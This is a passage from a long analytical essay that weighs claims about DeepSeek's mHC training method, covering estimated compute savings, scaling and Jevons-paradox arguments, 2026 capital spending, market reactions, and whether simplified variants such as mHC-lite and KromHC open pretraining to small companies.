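Later in 2026, researchers began to measure this kind of saving directly. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), which proposes another alternative to residual connections, uses compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an ordinary model's training compute would have to grow to match the new method's loss. The gain was 1.3 at 100 million parameters, 1.8 at 350 million and 1.7 at 1 billion, so a measurement at one model size can differ noticeably from the value at another.

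The most direct figure for mHC comes from *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that ordinary models needed 1.30 times as much compute as mHC models to reach the same loss. *xHC* supports a similar figure. Its researchers trained four models with each method at increasing compute budgets and fitted a curve to the losses to estimate how much compute xHC needed to match the other methods. Ordinary models needed 1.50 times as much compute as xHC models, and mHC models needed 1.19 times as much. Dividing the first ratio by the second suggests that ordinary models needed about 1.26 times as much compute as mHC models, but this estimate is rough because the two comparisons were made at different levels of loss.

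The two papers share a corresponding author and several institutions, and both report the same losses for their 18B models (1.799 for the ordinary one and 1.776 for mHC), so they are not two independent confirmations. Still, the group has no connection with DeepSeek and was promoting its own replacements for mHC, so it had no motive to exaggerate mHC's benefits. The gap of 0.023 between those two models is also close to DeepSeek's 0.021, which makes DeepSeek's result more credible.

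The models behind the curves in *xHC* were small. DeepSeek's 27B run took about 16 times as much compute as the largest of them, by the standard estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters in use. The curves also measure compute in arithmetic operations. mHC adds almost none of these, so the curves leave out most of the training time it adds. Qin and colleagues presumably count the same way. If DeepSeek's 6.7% overhead applies, the factors of 1.30 and 1.26 fall to about 1.22 and 1.18, and the savings in training time are 18% and 15%. It is encouraging that these are close to the 19% in the illustration, but some of the agreement is luck, because that figure changes so much with its inputs.

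The same group's benchmark scores bear on Sun's claim of "much higher performance". Over twelve tests, mHC raised the average from 40.6 to 44.8 in the 18B models and from 47.8 to 50.5 in the 28B models, though scores on HumanEval, a programming test, fell at both sizes. DeepSeek's average gain over eight tests was about 4.5 points. These results support the claim of higher performance well, but "much higher" is generous. The gain is still very good for an increase of under 7% in training time, and Sun's remark describes the tradeoff better than any of the headlines did.

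The evidence is consistent with a saving of perhaps 10 to 20% of training time at equal quality, for a team that can keep the overhead as low as DeepSeek did. A team whose code made training 30% slower would save nothing. On a run costing $5.5 million, a 10 to 20% saving is about $550,000 to $1.1 million. Any large developer would want that, but it is much smaller than the several-fold difference in cost that people associated with R1, and it doesn't make training cheap. Most of the saving probably comes from ByteDance's extra streams rather than from DeepSeek's constraint.

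In practice, mHC might not reduce spending on pretraining, because a developer with a fixed number of chips would usually train for just as long and take the better model.

A direct test would be to train ordinary and mHC models at several sizes on the same chips, with equally careful tuning, and plot the loss against hours of chip time instead of arithmetic operations. The hours would have to include restarts, so that any benefit from stability counted. Repeating some of the runs would show how much of a gap as small as 0.02 is due to chance. The factor by which mHC reduces chip time would be the number of chip-hours the ordinary model needs to reach the same loss as mHC, divided by the number mHC used.

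DeepSeek could supply much of this without training new models. It already has ordinary and mHC models at 3B, 9B and 27B, but the paper reports only the differences between their losses. If DeepSeek published the ordinary models' actual losses, outsiders could fit a curve to them instead of relying on a borrowed exponent and a guess about reducible loss.

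## The claim that better design can replace brute-force scaling

Saving 10 to 20% on pretraining would be useful, but it wouldn't change who can build the largest models or how. Some commentators still took mHC as a sign that the whole industry was turning from buying more computing power to designing better models.

Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a Principal Research Scientist at IBM, argued for this view on the company's podcast, Mixture of Experts. IBM's *CES 2026 AI highlights* (2026), the 9 January episode, spent about 13 minutes on mHC, with Hay and Martin Keen also on the panel. According to asapdba's repost of McConnon's article, El Maghraoui called brute force "increasingly inefficient and only affordable by a few large companies" and described mHC as "scaling AI more intelligently rather than just making it bigger". She also said that mHC would work better for the hardware and integrate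 easily with a company's own chips, such as IBM's accelerators.

She is right that brute force has diminishing returns. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the remaining reducible loss. Each doubling takes twice as much additional compute as the one before and lowers the loss by slightly less. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, which very few companies can pay for.

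Her point about hardware is weaker, because four streams demand more of a chip than one. According to *mHC*, DeepSeek's engineers wrote special low-level code for the method and ran part of it in a high-priority queue on the chip so that it wouldn't delay communication. They wrote most of that code in TileLang, a programming framework that they say kept the effort small, so another team could probably adapt the method to other chips. DeepSeek's V4 models, which use mHC, also run on Huawei's Ascend processors. But Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reports that DeepSeek worked closely with Huawei on this, which suggests that the integration wasn't easy.

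### The "muscle head era"

A week before the podcast, the technology research firm Constellation Research had made a bolder forecast. Constellation Research's *DeepSeek's paper latest evidence AI muscle head era coming to end* (2026) argued that the industry had answered every problem for two years with more chips, land, energy and debt. It expected "more engineering excellence and less muscle head logic" in 2026, and gave five reasons:

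- Google and Amazon were developing chips that threatened Nvidia's position.
- Investors were questioning capital spending and debt, particularly at Oracle and Meta.
- Nvidia had licensed technology from the chip company Groq and hired most of its staff, because Groq had a more cost-effective way of running models.
- Communities were starting to oppose data centers over electricity bills, and politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Ron DeSantis agreed with them.
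- Chinese companies, cut off from Nvidia's best chips until recently, were developing designs that need less compute.

These observations are reasonable, but most don't support the conclusion. Competition from Google and Amazon lowers the price of compute, as does Groq's cheaper way of running models, and lower prices normally lead customers to buy more. Investors' doubts and local opposition could limit construction, but they have little to do with model design, since a town that objects to a data center will object whether or not the models inside use mHC.

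The Chinese work is the only item on the list that involves mHC directly. If DeepSeek designs carefully because it can't get enough chips, it may well use more of them as soon as it can, which would weaken the claim that better design can replace scaling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the first half of that argument in April, when he said that researchers with limited compute come up with very smart algorithms.

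Constellation Research also quoted the paper's claim that mHC has "superior scalability compared to conventional HC". Scalability here means being able to train larger models without losing stability, so the quote is weak evidence that the race for size is ending.

The article's last sentence is more careful, stating that AI will become far more efficient and that this "potentially means less compute". The word "potentially" is important because a company can gain a great deal from better design and still double its number of chips. In her quoted remarks, El Maghraoui claims only that design matters more, and her phrase "rather than just making it bigger" allows for both better design and greater scale.

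Techzine predicted that good models on modest hardware would "likely lead to market volatility again", as R1 had. In its view, R1 had made investors doubt that the largest cloud companies could keep expanding their computing clusters, and those doubts "may now resurface".

### Why mHC adds to scaling

DeepSeek's researchers call the width of the residual stream "a new avenue for scaling", and they don't present mHC as a substitute for size. A developer can widen the stream while also adding compute and data.

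Adding streams also seems to offer limited room for improvement, since ByteDance found almost no gain beyond four when it tested plain HC. Adding compute has no such early limit, because each doubling still brings a gain, though a smaller one than the last. mHC's advantage in loss declines slightly at larger sizes, but this is only weak evidence that design matters less as models grow, because the amount of compute saved may not be shrinking.

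Suppose that mHC has the same effect as 1.24 times as much compute, as the estimate from Hoffmann's formula suggested, and that one company has ten times as much compute as another. If only the smaller company adopts mHC, the larger one's lead falls to about eightfold. But DeepSeek published mHC, so both companies can use it, which would leave the lead at tenfold. To close the gap through design alone, the smaller company would need about 11 separate improvements of that size and would have to keep its rival from using any of them.

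The better argument for design is that improvements compound. Five independent gains of 1.24 times each would multiply to 2.9 times, and a lab that finds several a year could make up for a serious shortage of chips. El Maghraoui might have had this in mind. In practice some gains overlap. *xHC*, for example, replaces mHC instead of adding to it. Better design also doesn't give a company a reason to stop buying chips, because the next doubling of compute still removes about 10% of the remaining reducible loss.

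### How efficiency can raise total use

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Commentators applied this "Jevons paradox" to DeepSeek within days of the R1 crash. Huxiu's *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (2026), a look back at several American podcasts, reports that the investor David Friedberg raised it on the All-In podcast on 31 January 2025. A few days later, IBM's chief executive argued similarly in Fortune (2025) that the falling cost of storage and processing had brought computing to many more users, and that AI would follow the same path.

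Whether total use rises or falls depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose a better design gives the same result with a fraction $s$ of the compute, so that the price of each result also falls to $s$ times what it was. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity $\varepsilon$: with an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity bought by about 2%. Customers then buy $s^{-\varepsilon}$ times as many results, each of which needs $s$ times as much compute, so total compute changes by a factor of

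$$s \times s^{-\varepsilon} = s^{1-\varepsilon}$$

With mHC, $s$ might be about 0.81. If the elasticity is 0.5, total compute falls by 10%. If it is 1, the saving and the extra demand cancel out. If it is 2, total compute rises by 23%.

These elasticities are only examples, but conditions in 2026 suggest that the real one is high. Gordon reported in April that processing power was in short supply, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited usage to cope with surging demand. When customers are already waiting for compute, others will quickly use whatever a better design frees up.

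Competition is another reason for a rebound in training. A lab that uses mHC to finish training early will fall behind if its rivals also use mHC but keep training.

Meta expected efficiency and spending to rise together. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the company as saying in October that Muse, its AI system, takes a lot of compute to run but should become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That would be a far larger gain than mHC offers, but Meta still raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion.

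Chips follow the same pattern. The podcast episode in which El Maghraoui discussed mHC opened with Nvidia's new Rubin platform, which, according to IBM's summary, performs five times as well as the previous generation and cuts the cost of each token tenfold. In its coverage of CES, the consumer electronics show where Nvidia presented Rubin, Scientific American wrote that the AI build-out was already driving up energy use and costs, and that "no amount of chip efficiency can compensate".

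### Spending in 2026

Capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, is the best public guide to how much compute the big cloud companies are adding. In late January 2026, analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet to spend a combined $475 billion or so that year, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal (2026). That estimate was much too low. The table gives Fitzgerald's record of the companies' own forecasts for 2026, in billions of dollars.

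| Company | January forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, notes that the total is nearly three times what it was two years earlier. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before and 22% more than in the previous quarter. Amazon and Google both said they would spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

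Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion between July and October. It blamed other companies' late delivery of computing capacity, so the cut reflects a shortage of compute rather than lower demand for it.

Not all capital spending buys compute. About $28 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the third quarter went to businesses other than cloud, and roughly a third of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to data centers rather than servers and networking. Higher chip and memory prices may also account for some of the increase. But the increase is so large, and each generation of chips so much faster, that these companies are almost certainly adding far more compute than in 2025.

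This clearly goes against the forecast that 2026 would bring less brute-force scaling. It doesn't prove that the Jevons paradox applies to AI, because demand could have grown this much without any gains in efficiency. It is also weak evidence about mHC, whose effect would be too small to see in totals like these.

The forecast of more engineering excellence was more accurate. Gordon reports that DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic charged $25. DeepSeek estimated that the model was only three to six months behind the best. Gordon attributes such prices to Chinese developers having to become more efficient because chips were scarce. DeepSeek may have accepted thin margins, but it's hard to explain why its competitors' prices were seven to nine times higher unless DeepSeek had some advantage in design. Little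 of that advantage can come from mHC, which makes a model of a given size slightly more expensive to run.

### Market reactions

Techzine's forecast of volatility did not come true in January. In a story carried by Insurance Journal on 27 January, almost four weeks after the mHC paper, Bloomberg called the fear that AI had become much cheaper to develop "largely a mirage so far" and said that Nvidia's shares had risen 58% since the R1 selloff. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described the selloff as a "massive overreaction". The story doesn't mention mHC. Investors were worried instead about overbuilding, circular deals between AI companies, and whether OpenAI could spend the more than $1 trillion it had committed to infrastructure.

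The release of V4 on 24 April was a better test, because investors could react to a product that used mHC. Weijin (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, notes that Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% that day, whereas they had fallen 17% after R1's release. The following Monday, stock markets in South Korea and Taiwan reached new highs.

A Reuters story in the Deccan Herald attributed the calm mostly to investors having become used to cheap, efficient models from companies with limited compute. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, said the release "followed a rather predictable path", since researchers everywhere had been working on better architectures and efficiency. He added that share prices already allowed for new competitors. The mHC paper was one of many publications that made V4 predictable, so publishing the method four months early may have slightly softened the reaction.

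Gordon reports that shares in two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas, fell by more than 9%, while SMIC, which makes the Huawei processors that V4 runs on, rose 10% in Hong Kong. So an efficient new model hurt rival model makers and helped a chipmaker, which is nearly the reverse of what Techzine had in mind. Many things affect share prices on a given day, and Nvidia's gain may have had nothing to do with DeepSeek, but the market did not react as it had in January 2025.

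Doubts about the cloud companies' expansion returned in the autumn because of the companies' own accounts. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, came to $62 billion over the past twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Constellation Research was therefore right that investors would keep asking about capital spending. The companies still kept spending, and Amazon told investors, "We can fund this plan."

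### DeepSeek's own spending

DeepSeek is the company most associated with doing more with fewer resources, but it spent much of 2026 seeking more of them. In April, according to Gordon, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek wanted outside investors mainly to keep its researchers from leaving for more highly valued labs. By the autumn, the emphasis had moved to compute.

*Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) reports that the company's first outside funding round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan. That same month, *DeepSeek hiring points to AI infrastructure ambitions beyond rented compute* (Liang, 2026) found signs in the company's recruitment that it wanted its own infrastructure. In July, *DeepSeek targets new funding round to boost AI computing power* (The News International, 2026) reported preliminary talks on a second round to pay for data centers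 and computing capacity.

Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek raises $8bn and buys into a robot maker*, put DeepSeek's second funding round at $8 billion in August, days after the company had warned of a price rise. By October the target had doubled to about 100 billion yuan. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) called computing power the round's "central priority" and said DeepSeek was building a large data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gives the final size as nearly $16 billion.

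The two rounds total about $23 billion, less than half of what Google spent on capital projects in the third quarter. Huxiu reports that Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November. DeepSeek still has good reason to economize, but its plans for the new money suggest that it sees a shortage of compute as a limit on its models that better design has eased but not removed.

DeepSeek's models are likely to grow as well. An unnamed industry analyst cited by Global Times believes that DeepSeek is already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion in V4-Pro. The analyst expects most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027. Global Times adds that spending on compute could rise several times over. These estimates come from one person and may be well off, but they suggest that the industry doesn't expect better design to replace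 size.

More money could also weaken the incentive to design well. Huxiu recalls that in 2025 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wondered whether a startup given $200 million at the outset would bother with the kind of memory optimization DeepSeek had done, and suggested that $2 million might produce more innovation. DeepSeek now has far more than $200 million, but so far it has kept economizing. It released V4.1 Flash, which has a compressed attention cache, three months after the first funding round closed.

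## The claim that mHC opens model training to smaller companies

DeepSeek spent much of 2026 raising billions of dollars for computing power, but in January some commentators had taken its mHC paper as good news for companies with very little money. In an article for IBM, in the copy posted by asapdba, McConnon writes that a lower cost of pretraining "unlocks the power of LLMs to smaller companies and individual developers" and concludes that DeepSeek's breakthroughs are "poised to revolutionize the AI landscape for smaller and midsize companies".

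Both claims are McConnon's, and none of the experts quoted in the article makes them. Chris Hay makes the narrower point that he likes how DeepSeek's researchers take their innovations and "open them up to the world, let people try [them] out". Hay could be right even if McConnon is wrong, because a university group can try mHC on a tiny model without bringing any small company closer to training a useful one.

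There is a decent case for the larger claim. DeepSeek published the equations, so nobody has to pay for them or work them out again. mHC gives a better model for the same money, which matters most to a team that can't raise its budget. Yang and Gao also released free code for mHC-lite, their simplified version, which they dated 12 January, less than two weeks after DeepSeek's paper.

### Four kinds of access

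"Access" to language models can mean at least four things, and mHC affects each of them differently.

| Kind of access | What the company pays for | What mHC changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a model | A great deal of chip time, training text and specialist engineers | Perhaps 10 to 20% less training time at equal quality |
| Adapting a model | A short extra round of training on the company's own examples | No direct saving, though the starting model may be better |
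| Running a model | Chips with enough memory to hold it | Slightly more work for every token |
| Buying use of a model | A fee per token | No direct saving |

McConnon starts from pretraining and concludes that smaller organizations will find it easier to "access powerful foundation models". But companies can use a model without pretraining one, and most will never pretrain their own.

Adapting an existing model is far cheaper than training one from scratch. A speaker on IBM's podcast episode *DeepSeek facts vs. hype, model distillation and open-source competition* described using a laptop to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on about a thousand lines of examples. The model then did basic arithmetic as well as GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, though basic arithmetic is a narrow test. The speaker contrasted this with the 5.5 million dollars that DeepSeek had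 reported for V3.

A later paper, *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026), applies mHC to methods that adapt a model by training only a small number of parameters.

### What a saving of a fifth buys

If mHC cut the cost of pretraining by a fifth, the top of the estimated range, a run like DeepSeek-V3's would cost $4.4 million instead of the $5.5 million given by IBM. That would bring the run within budget only for firms that have between those two amounts to spend, and there can't be many of them. A firm with $200,000 still couldn't afford it, and a firm with $50 million already could, though it would save $1.1 million or get a better model.

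Not every pretraining run costs millions, however. DeepSeek trained V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it paid about $1.70 per billion billion operations. At that rate, one run of the 27B model in the mHC paper would cost about $11,000, which many small companies could afford.

The resulting models wouldn't be much use to smaller companies. With mHC, DeepSeek's 27B model scored 63.4 on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions. The base model described in *Motif 3*, which also uses a form of mHC, scored 86.2 but took about 150 times as much compute to train. The two teams may have run the test differently, but that would hardly explain a gap of 23 points. Since anyone can download the stronger kind of model, a company has little reason to pretrain a weaker one unless it needs something existing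 models handle badly, such as a rare language or an unusual kind of data.

At this size, mHC also saves very little money. A fifth of $11,000 is $2,200, probably less than the company would pay an engineer for the time needed to get mHC working well.

### The engineering barrier

mHC is harder to implement well than it looks from the equations. DeepSeek needed custom chip code, recalculation and a special communication schedule to keep the added training time to 6.7%, and a team whose version slowed training by 30% would gain nothing from using it.

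The Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure shows why custom code matters. Each of its 20 rounds rescales the columns and then the rows. The 27B model has about 60 mixing steps, so one pass through the network involves about 2,400 rescalings. The arithmetic is trivial because each table has only 16 entries, but simple code starts a separate small program on the chip for each operation, and starting the program can take longer than running it. According to *mHC*, DeepSeek's engineers put all 20 rounds into a single program, or kernel. They wrote another kernel for the backward pass, which recalculates the rounds on the chip instead of fetching them from memory. Two more kernels compute the other weights, and two others apply the weights to the streams.

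Memory is the next obstacle. To save memory, DeepSeek's engineers stored the four streams only at intervals and recalculated the rest. By the paper's formula, the best interval for 60 steps and four streams is about six steps, which cuts this part of the storage from about 360 vectors per token to about 76.

The special schedule matters only to a team that splits a model's layers across several machines. A small model fits on one machine, so its developers can ignore that part of the paper. mHC is therefore easiest to adopt for the smallest models, where it also saves the least money.

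Yang and Gao noted in January that DeepSeek's specialized kernel was not publicly available. McConnon's article credits DeepSeek with continuing to open source its work, but at first other teams couldn't simply reuse the kernel because they had only a description of it.

### mHC-lite and KromHC

Two academic groups tried to remove the need for special code by building the mixing table without Sinkhorn-Knopp and its repeated rounds.

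mHC-lite relies on a theorem from the 1940s: every doubly stochastic table is a weighted average of tables that merely reorder the streams. Two streams have only two orderings, one that leaves them in place and one that swaps them. Taking 70% of the first and 30% of the second gives a table with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Four streams have 24 orderings, so the network produces 24 positive weights that sum to 1 and averages the 24 reordering tables accordingly. The rows and columns then sum to 1 apart from rounding, whereas mHC's columns can be well off. The whole calculation is one small matrix multiplication, which any standard toolkit can do.

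The drawback is that the number of orderings grows very quickly, reaching 40,320 for eight streams. Zhou, Gu and colleagues at Imperial College London addressed this in *KromHC* (2026). Their method arranges four streams in a two-by-two grid and mixes them first in one direction and then in the other, using one learned proportion each time. If the proportions are 70% and 90%, the first new stream takes 63%, 27%, 7% and 3% of the old ones. The combined table is always doubly stochastic, and eight streams need only one more proportion.

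KromHC is less flexible in return. Two numbers determine its four-stream table, while a general doubly stochastic table of that size has nine free numbers. KromHC can't, for instance, move every stream along by one place. This lost flexibility seems to make little difference in the tests.

| Test | Ordinary | HC | mHC | mHC-lite | KromHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Gao, 0.36B, loss on OpenWebText | 3.242 | 3.248 | 3.198 | 3.198 | – |
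| Yang and Gao, 0.36B, loss on FineWeb-Edu | 3.240 | 3.244 | 3.204 | 3.185 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, 60M, training loss | 3.490 | – | 3.493 | 3.484 | 3.488 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 186M, training loss | 2.971 | – | 2.964 | 2.972 | 2.966 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 186M, average over 22 tasks (higher is better) | 14.8 | – | 16.0 | 13.2 | 16.9 |

The simplified methods do about as well as mHC, but these numbers are too noisy to rank the three reliably. At 186M parameters, mHC-lite's task score is 1.6 points lower than the ordinary model's even though their losses are practically the same, so KromHC's 0.9-point lead over mHC could easily be chance.

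The two groups disagree about how much any of these methods improves on an ordinary model, which is the more interesting question for a small team. In Yang and Gao's 0.36B models, mHC lowered the loss by about 0.04, twice the reduction DeepSeek reported at 27B. Plain HC didn't help at all, although it had produced most of the gain in benchmark scores in DeepSeek's test. But Yang and Gao trained on only 1.3 billion tokens, fewer than four per parameter. Zhou and colleagues used the more usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter and found that mHC lowered the loss by just 0.007 at 186M parameters and slightly raised it at 60M.

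One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues had a stronger baseline model. They used Nanochat, a free project for training small language models. Every layer of a Nanochat model already learns how strongly to weight the residual stream and the network's original input. These few learned weights add almost no computation. If they capture part of the benefit of mHC, a small team might do better to start with them.

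Using more than four streams may improve models further. When Zhou and colleagues increased KromHC from 4 streams to 8 and then 16, the loss kept falling, whereas ByteDance had found almost no gain beyond four with plain HC. But 16 streams added 11.4 million parameters to a 186M-parameter model and required moving four times as much data as 4 streams.

The speed results are encouraging but incomplete. Zhou and colleagues compared all three methods in PyTorch, the standard free toolkit, without custom kernels. mHC-lite processed 9% more tokens per second than mHC, and KromHC processed 19% more. The mHC-lite and KromHC researchers both acknowledge that DeepSeek's optimized mHC may be faster than their own version of it. Zhou and colleagues also give speeds only relative to mHC, so a team can't tell how much slower KromHC is than an ordinary model.

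Yang and Gao argue that mHC-lite would be faster even than DeepSeek's own code for mHC. In their tests mHC-lite ran faster than plain HC, and they take DeepSeek's mHC to be 6.7% slower than HC. But DeepSeek's paper presents the 6.7% as the extra training time that mHC introduces, and doesn't say it was measured against HC. The wording more naturally means extra time over an ordinary model, in which case their argument fails.

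With either method, the chip still has to read, write and store the four streams. KromHC used only about 1% less memory than mHC. The two methods make mHC much easier to program, but a team that wants an overhead near 6.7% will probably still need some custom code.

### Pretraining with mHC outside DeepSeek

Several groups outside DeepSeek have pretrained models with mHC or a variant of it. The costs in this table are rough estimates for a single run at the rate DeepSeek paid for V3. University code is usually less efficient, so the small runs may have cost several times as much.

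| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest mHC-lite model | 0.36 billion | 1.3 billion | $5 |
| Larger KromHC model | 0.19 billion | 3.7 billion | $7 |
| *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) | 0.78 billion | 3.2 billion | $25 |
| DeepSeek's 27B test model, for comparison | 4.14 billion | 262 billion | $11,000 |
| *Motif 3* | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | $1.7 million |

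The first three show that Hay was right. Yang and Gao used a single machine with eight chips, and Zhou and colleagues used four or eight workstation cards. For *Ablate and Rescue*, researchers built a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 design, with four mHC streams to study what the streams do. An individual developer could afford any of these runs. None of the models would be much use to a business, but outsiders have used them to test, criticize and simplify the method.

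Motif 3 is much better evidence for McConnon's claim. In *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) describe its developer, Motif Technologies, as a South Korean startup with fewer than 30 people and $17 million in funding. It had 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and all the compute for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. Kan, Wang and Patel call Motif 3 the best open model from outside China, ahead of Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Ultra and of Inkling, from the far richer startup Thinking Machines.

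Motif, a small company, did pretrain a strong model with mHC in 2026, but it is doubtful that mHC made this possible. If the final run cost about $1.7 million and mHC cut its cost by a fifth, an equally good run without mHC would have cost about $2.1 million. The saving of around $400,000 would be under 3% of the $15 million. This estimate is crude, but it shows how much of a project's budget goes on things other than the final run.

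Motif also did not measure what mHC contributed. In describing the model's design and pretraining, *Motif 3* reports controlled comparisons on models of about 10 billion parameters for the attention method, the experts' activation function and a technique for spreading work among experts, but not for mHC.

Other free resources probably mattered more. About 70% of Motif's training text came from collections that Nvidia had released publicly. Motif also used a compressed form of attention, a way of predicting several tokens at once and a fast matrix-multiplication library, all of which DeepSeek had published. Motif's use of these resources supports Hay's remark about openness, although mHC is only a small part of what it used.

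Motif also had skills that most small companies lack. It was a spin-off from Moreh, which makes software for AI infrastructure. Motif's engineers found the obvious way of coding mHC inefficient, so they replaced the matrix multiplications with simpler operations and wrote their own kernel. The B200's large memory, combined with other memory savings, let them train a 314-billion-parameter model without dividing its layers among machines, so they avoided DeepSeek's scheduling problem. Motif has released example code for its training optimizations, which should help the next team.

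Even then, $17 million in funding was barely enough. Motif was competing in a government programme that subsidized contestants' chips, data and hiring, so it may not have covered the full cost itself. The government eliminated Motif in August, ending that support, after it came first on benchmarks but last in both expert review and user testing. Kan and colleagues found the decision baffling and warned that Motif might have to leave Korea to find enough capital and compute. They describe a project of this size as "well within budget for every major nation state", but a nation state has far more money than the individual developer McConnon describes.

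### Using models that others have trained

A small company can benefit from mHC without training anything, because DeepSeek's V4 models use it and anyone can download them. DeepSeek pays for the pretraining and engineering, and the small company gets whatever improvement in quality mHC brought. This is a more realistic route to "powerful foundation models" than the one in McConnon's article.

Use of open models was growing. At the start of September, Kan and colleagues reported a significant increase over the previous month in the tokens that open models processed on OpenRouter, a service that sells developers access to many models. The figure covers all open models and customers, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from DeepSeek or small firms.

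Running a large open model privately still takes powerful hardware. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3 NVFP4* offers a compressed version of Motif 3 that runs on two B200 chips. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 157 gigabytes. A small company could afford two chips, but not the 768 that Motif had.

Paying a provider to use its model is usually cheaper still. At an assumed price of $5 an hour each, renting the two chips costs a company about $7,300 a month. If its staff and customers generate a million tokens of answers a day, DeepSeek's April price for V4-Pro, $3.48 per million output tokens, comes to about $105 a month, plus a charge for input text. The company would have to generate around 70 times as much, or about 800 tokens every second, day and night, before renting the chips paid off. DeepSeek can charge so little partly because it shares its chips among many customers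 and keeps them busy. A small firm normally runs its own model only if it has very heavy use or must keep its data in-house.

Relying on other companies' models is risky even when it is cheaper. Kan and colleagues point out that licences for open models are becoming more restrictive. For example, any business that sells access to models and makes more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with the Chinese company Moonshot before it can offer Kimi K3. Most small firms fall below that limit. The larger worry is that a developer may stop releasing new models, leaving its users with an ageing one. Kan and colleagues see pretraining one's own model as the only complete protection, but that would take a budget closer to Motif's than to what an ordinary small company could afford, even with mHC.

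## What analysts said the paper showed about DeepSeek

On 2 January, two days after the mHC paper was published, Business Insider interviewed two market analysts about it. One of them, Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research, called the approach a "striking breakthrough" and saw the paper as a statement of DeepSeek's internal capabilities. She said the company had redesigned its training system from end to end and could pair "rapid experimentation with highly unconventional research ideas".

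Lian Jye Su of Omdia thought DeepSeek's willingness to publish important findings showed "a newfound confidence in the Chinese AI industry", and he described openness as "a strategic advantage and key differentiator".

Pierre-Carl Langlais, cofounder of the French AI startup Pleias, wrote on LinkedIn that the "actual flex" was DeepSeek's ability to re-engineer every dimension of its training environment. "That's what makes [DeepSeek] a frontier lab," he added. McConnon quoted the post in her IBM article, which asapdba reposted.

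Sun's phrase "striking breakthrough" spread furthest and gained authority as it was repeated. Business Insider attributed it to "analysts" in its introduction, although the article quotes only Sun using it. Three days later, Scollon (2026), in *DeepSeek boasts another AI “breakthrough”*, credited it to "one AI researcher", while admitting to not understanding the technical details.

The phrase is too strong as a verdict on the method, because ByteDance's HC had already produced about four fifths of the benchmark gain. Song Linqi of City University of Hong Kong also saw mHC as extending an existing idea, according to MEXC's *DeepSeek’s mHC debut meets skepticism ahead of peer validation*. This objection doesn't apply to Langlais's argument, which doesn't require mHC to be very original.

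### The engineering behind mHC

The paper supports Langlais fairly well. *mHC* devotes about three pages to engineering, more than it gives to the constraint. According to its formulas, merging operations nearly halved the data that four streams move at each step. DeepSeek's engineers also reworked memory use and communication between chips. A team with only the mathematical idea could easily have produced a better model that was too slow to be worth training.

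Still, Langlais and Sun overstate how much DeepSeek changed. The test models kept the general design of DeepSeek-V3, and the communication schedule extends one DeepSeek had already built for V3. The paper also gives no training time for mHC without the optimizations, so readers can't tell how much time they saved.

A company does not have to be a frontier lab to do this kind of work. Motif wrote its own mHC kernel, though it had DeepSeek's paper to follow.

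In mHC, the constraint keeps signals from growing out of control, and the engineers' work limits the extra memory and time. Some coverage missed the engineering. MEXC's *DeepSeek Introduces mHC Architecture to Improve Large Model Training* reported that mHC needed "minimal infrastructure adjustments", which is close to the opposite of what the paper describes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Signals Next AI Model Direction With New Training Research* credited the constraint, instead of the engineering, with limiting compute and memory use. MEXC also reported a more accurate view from Guo Song of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who thought mHC's infrastructure might be too advanced for smaller research institutions.

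DeepSeek's later work is good evidence for Langlais's view. In June the company presented DSpark, a system for speculative decoding, in which a process that needs little compute drafts several tokens and the large model then checks them together. DSpark makes models run up to 85% faster, according to *Faster AI, lower costs* (Jiang, 2026). Raschka describes how DeepSeek's engineers also reworked mHC for V4.1 Flash so that a chip can do more of the mixing in a single pass.

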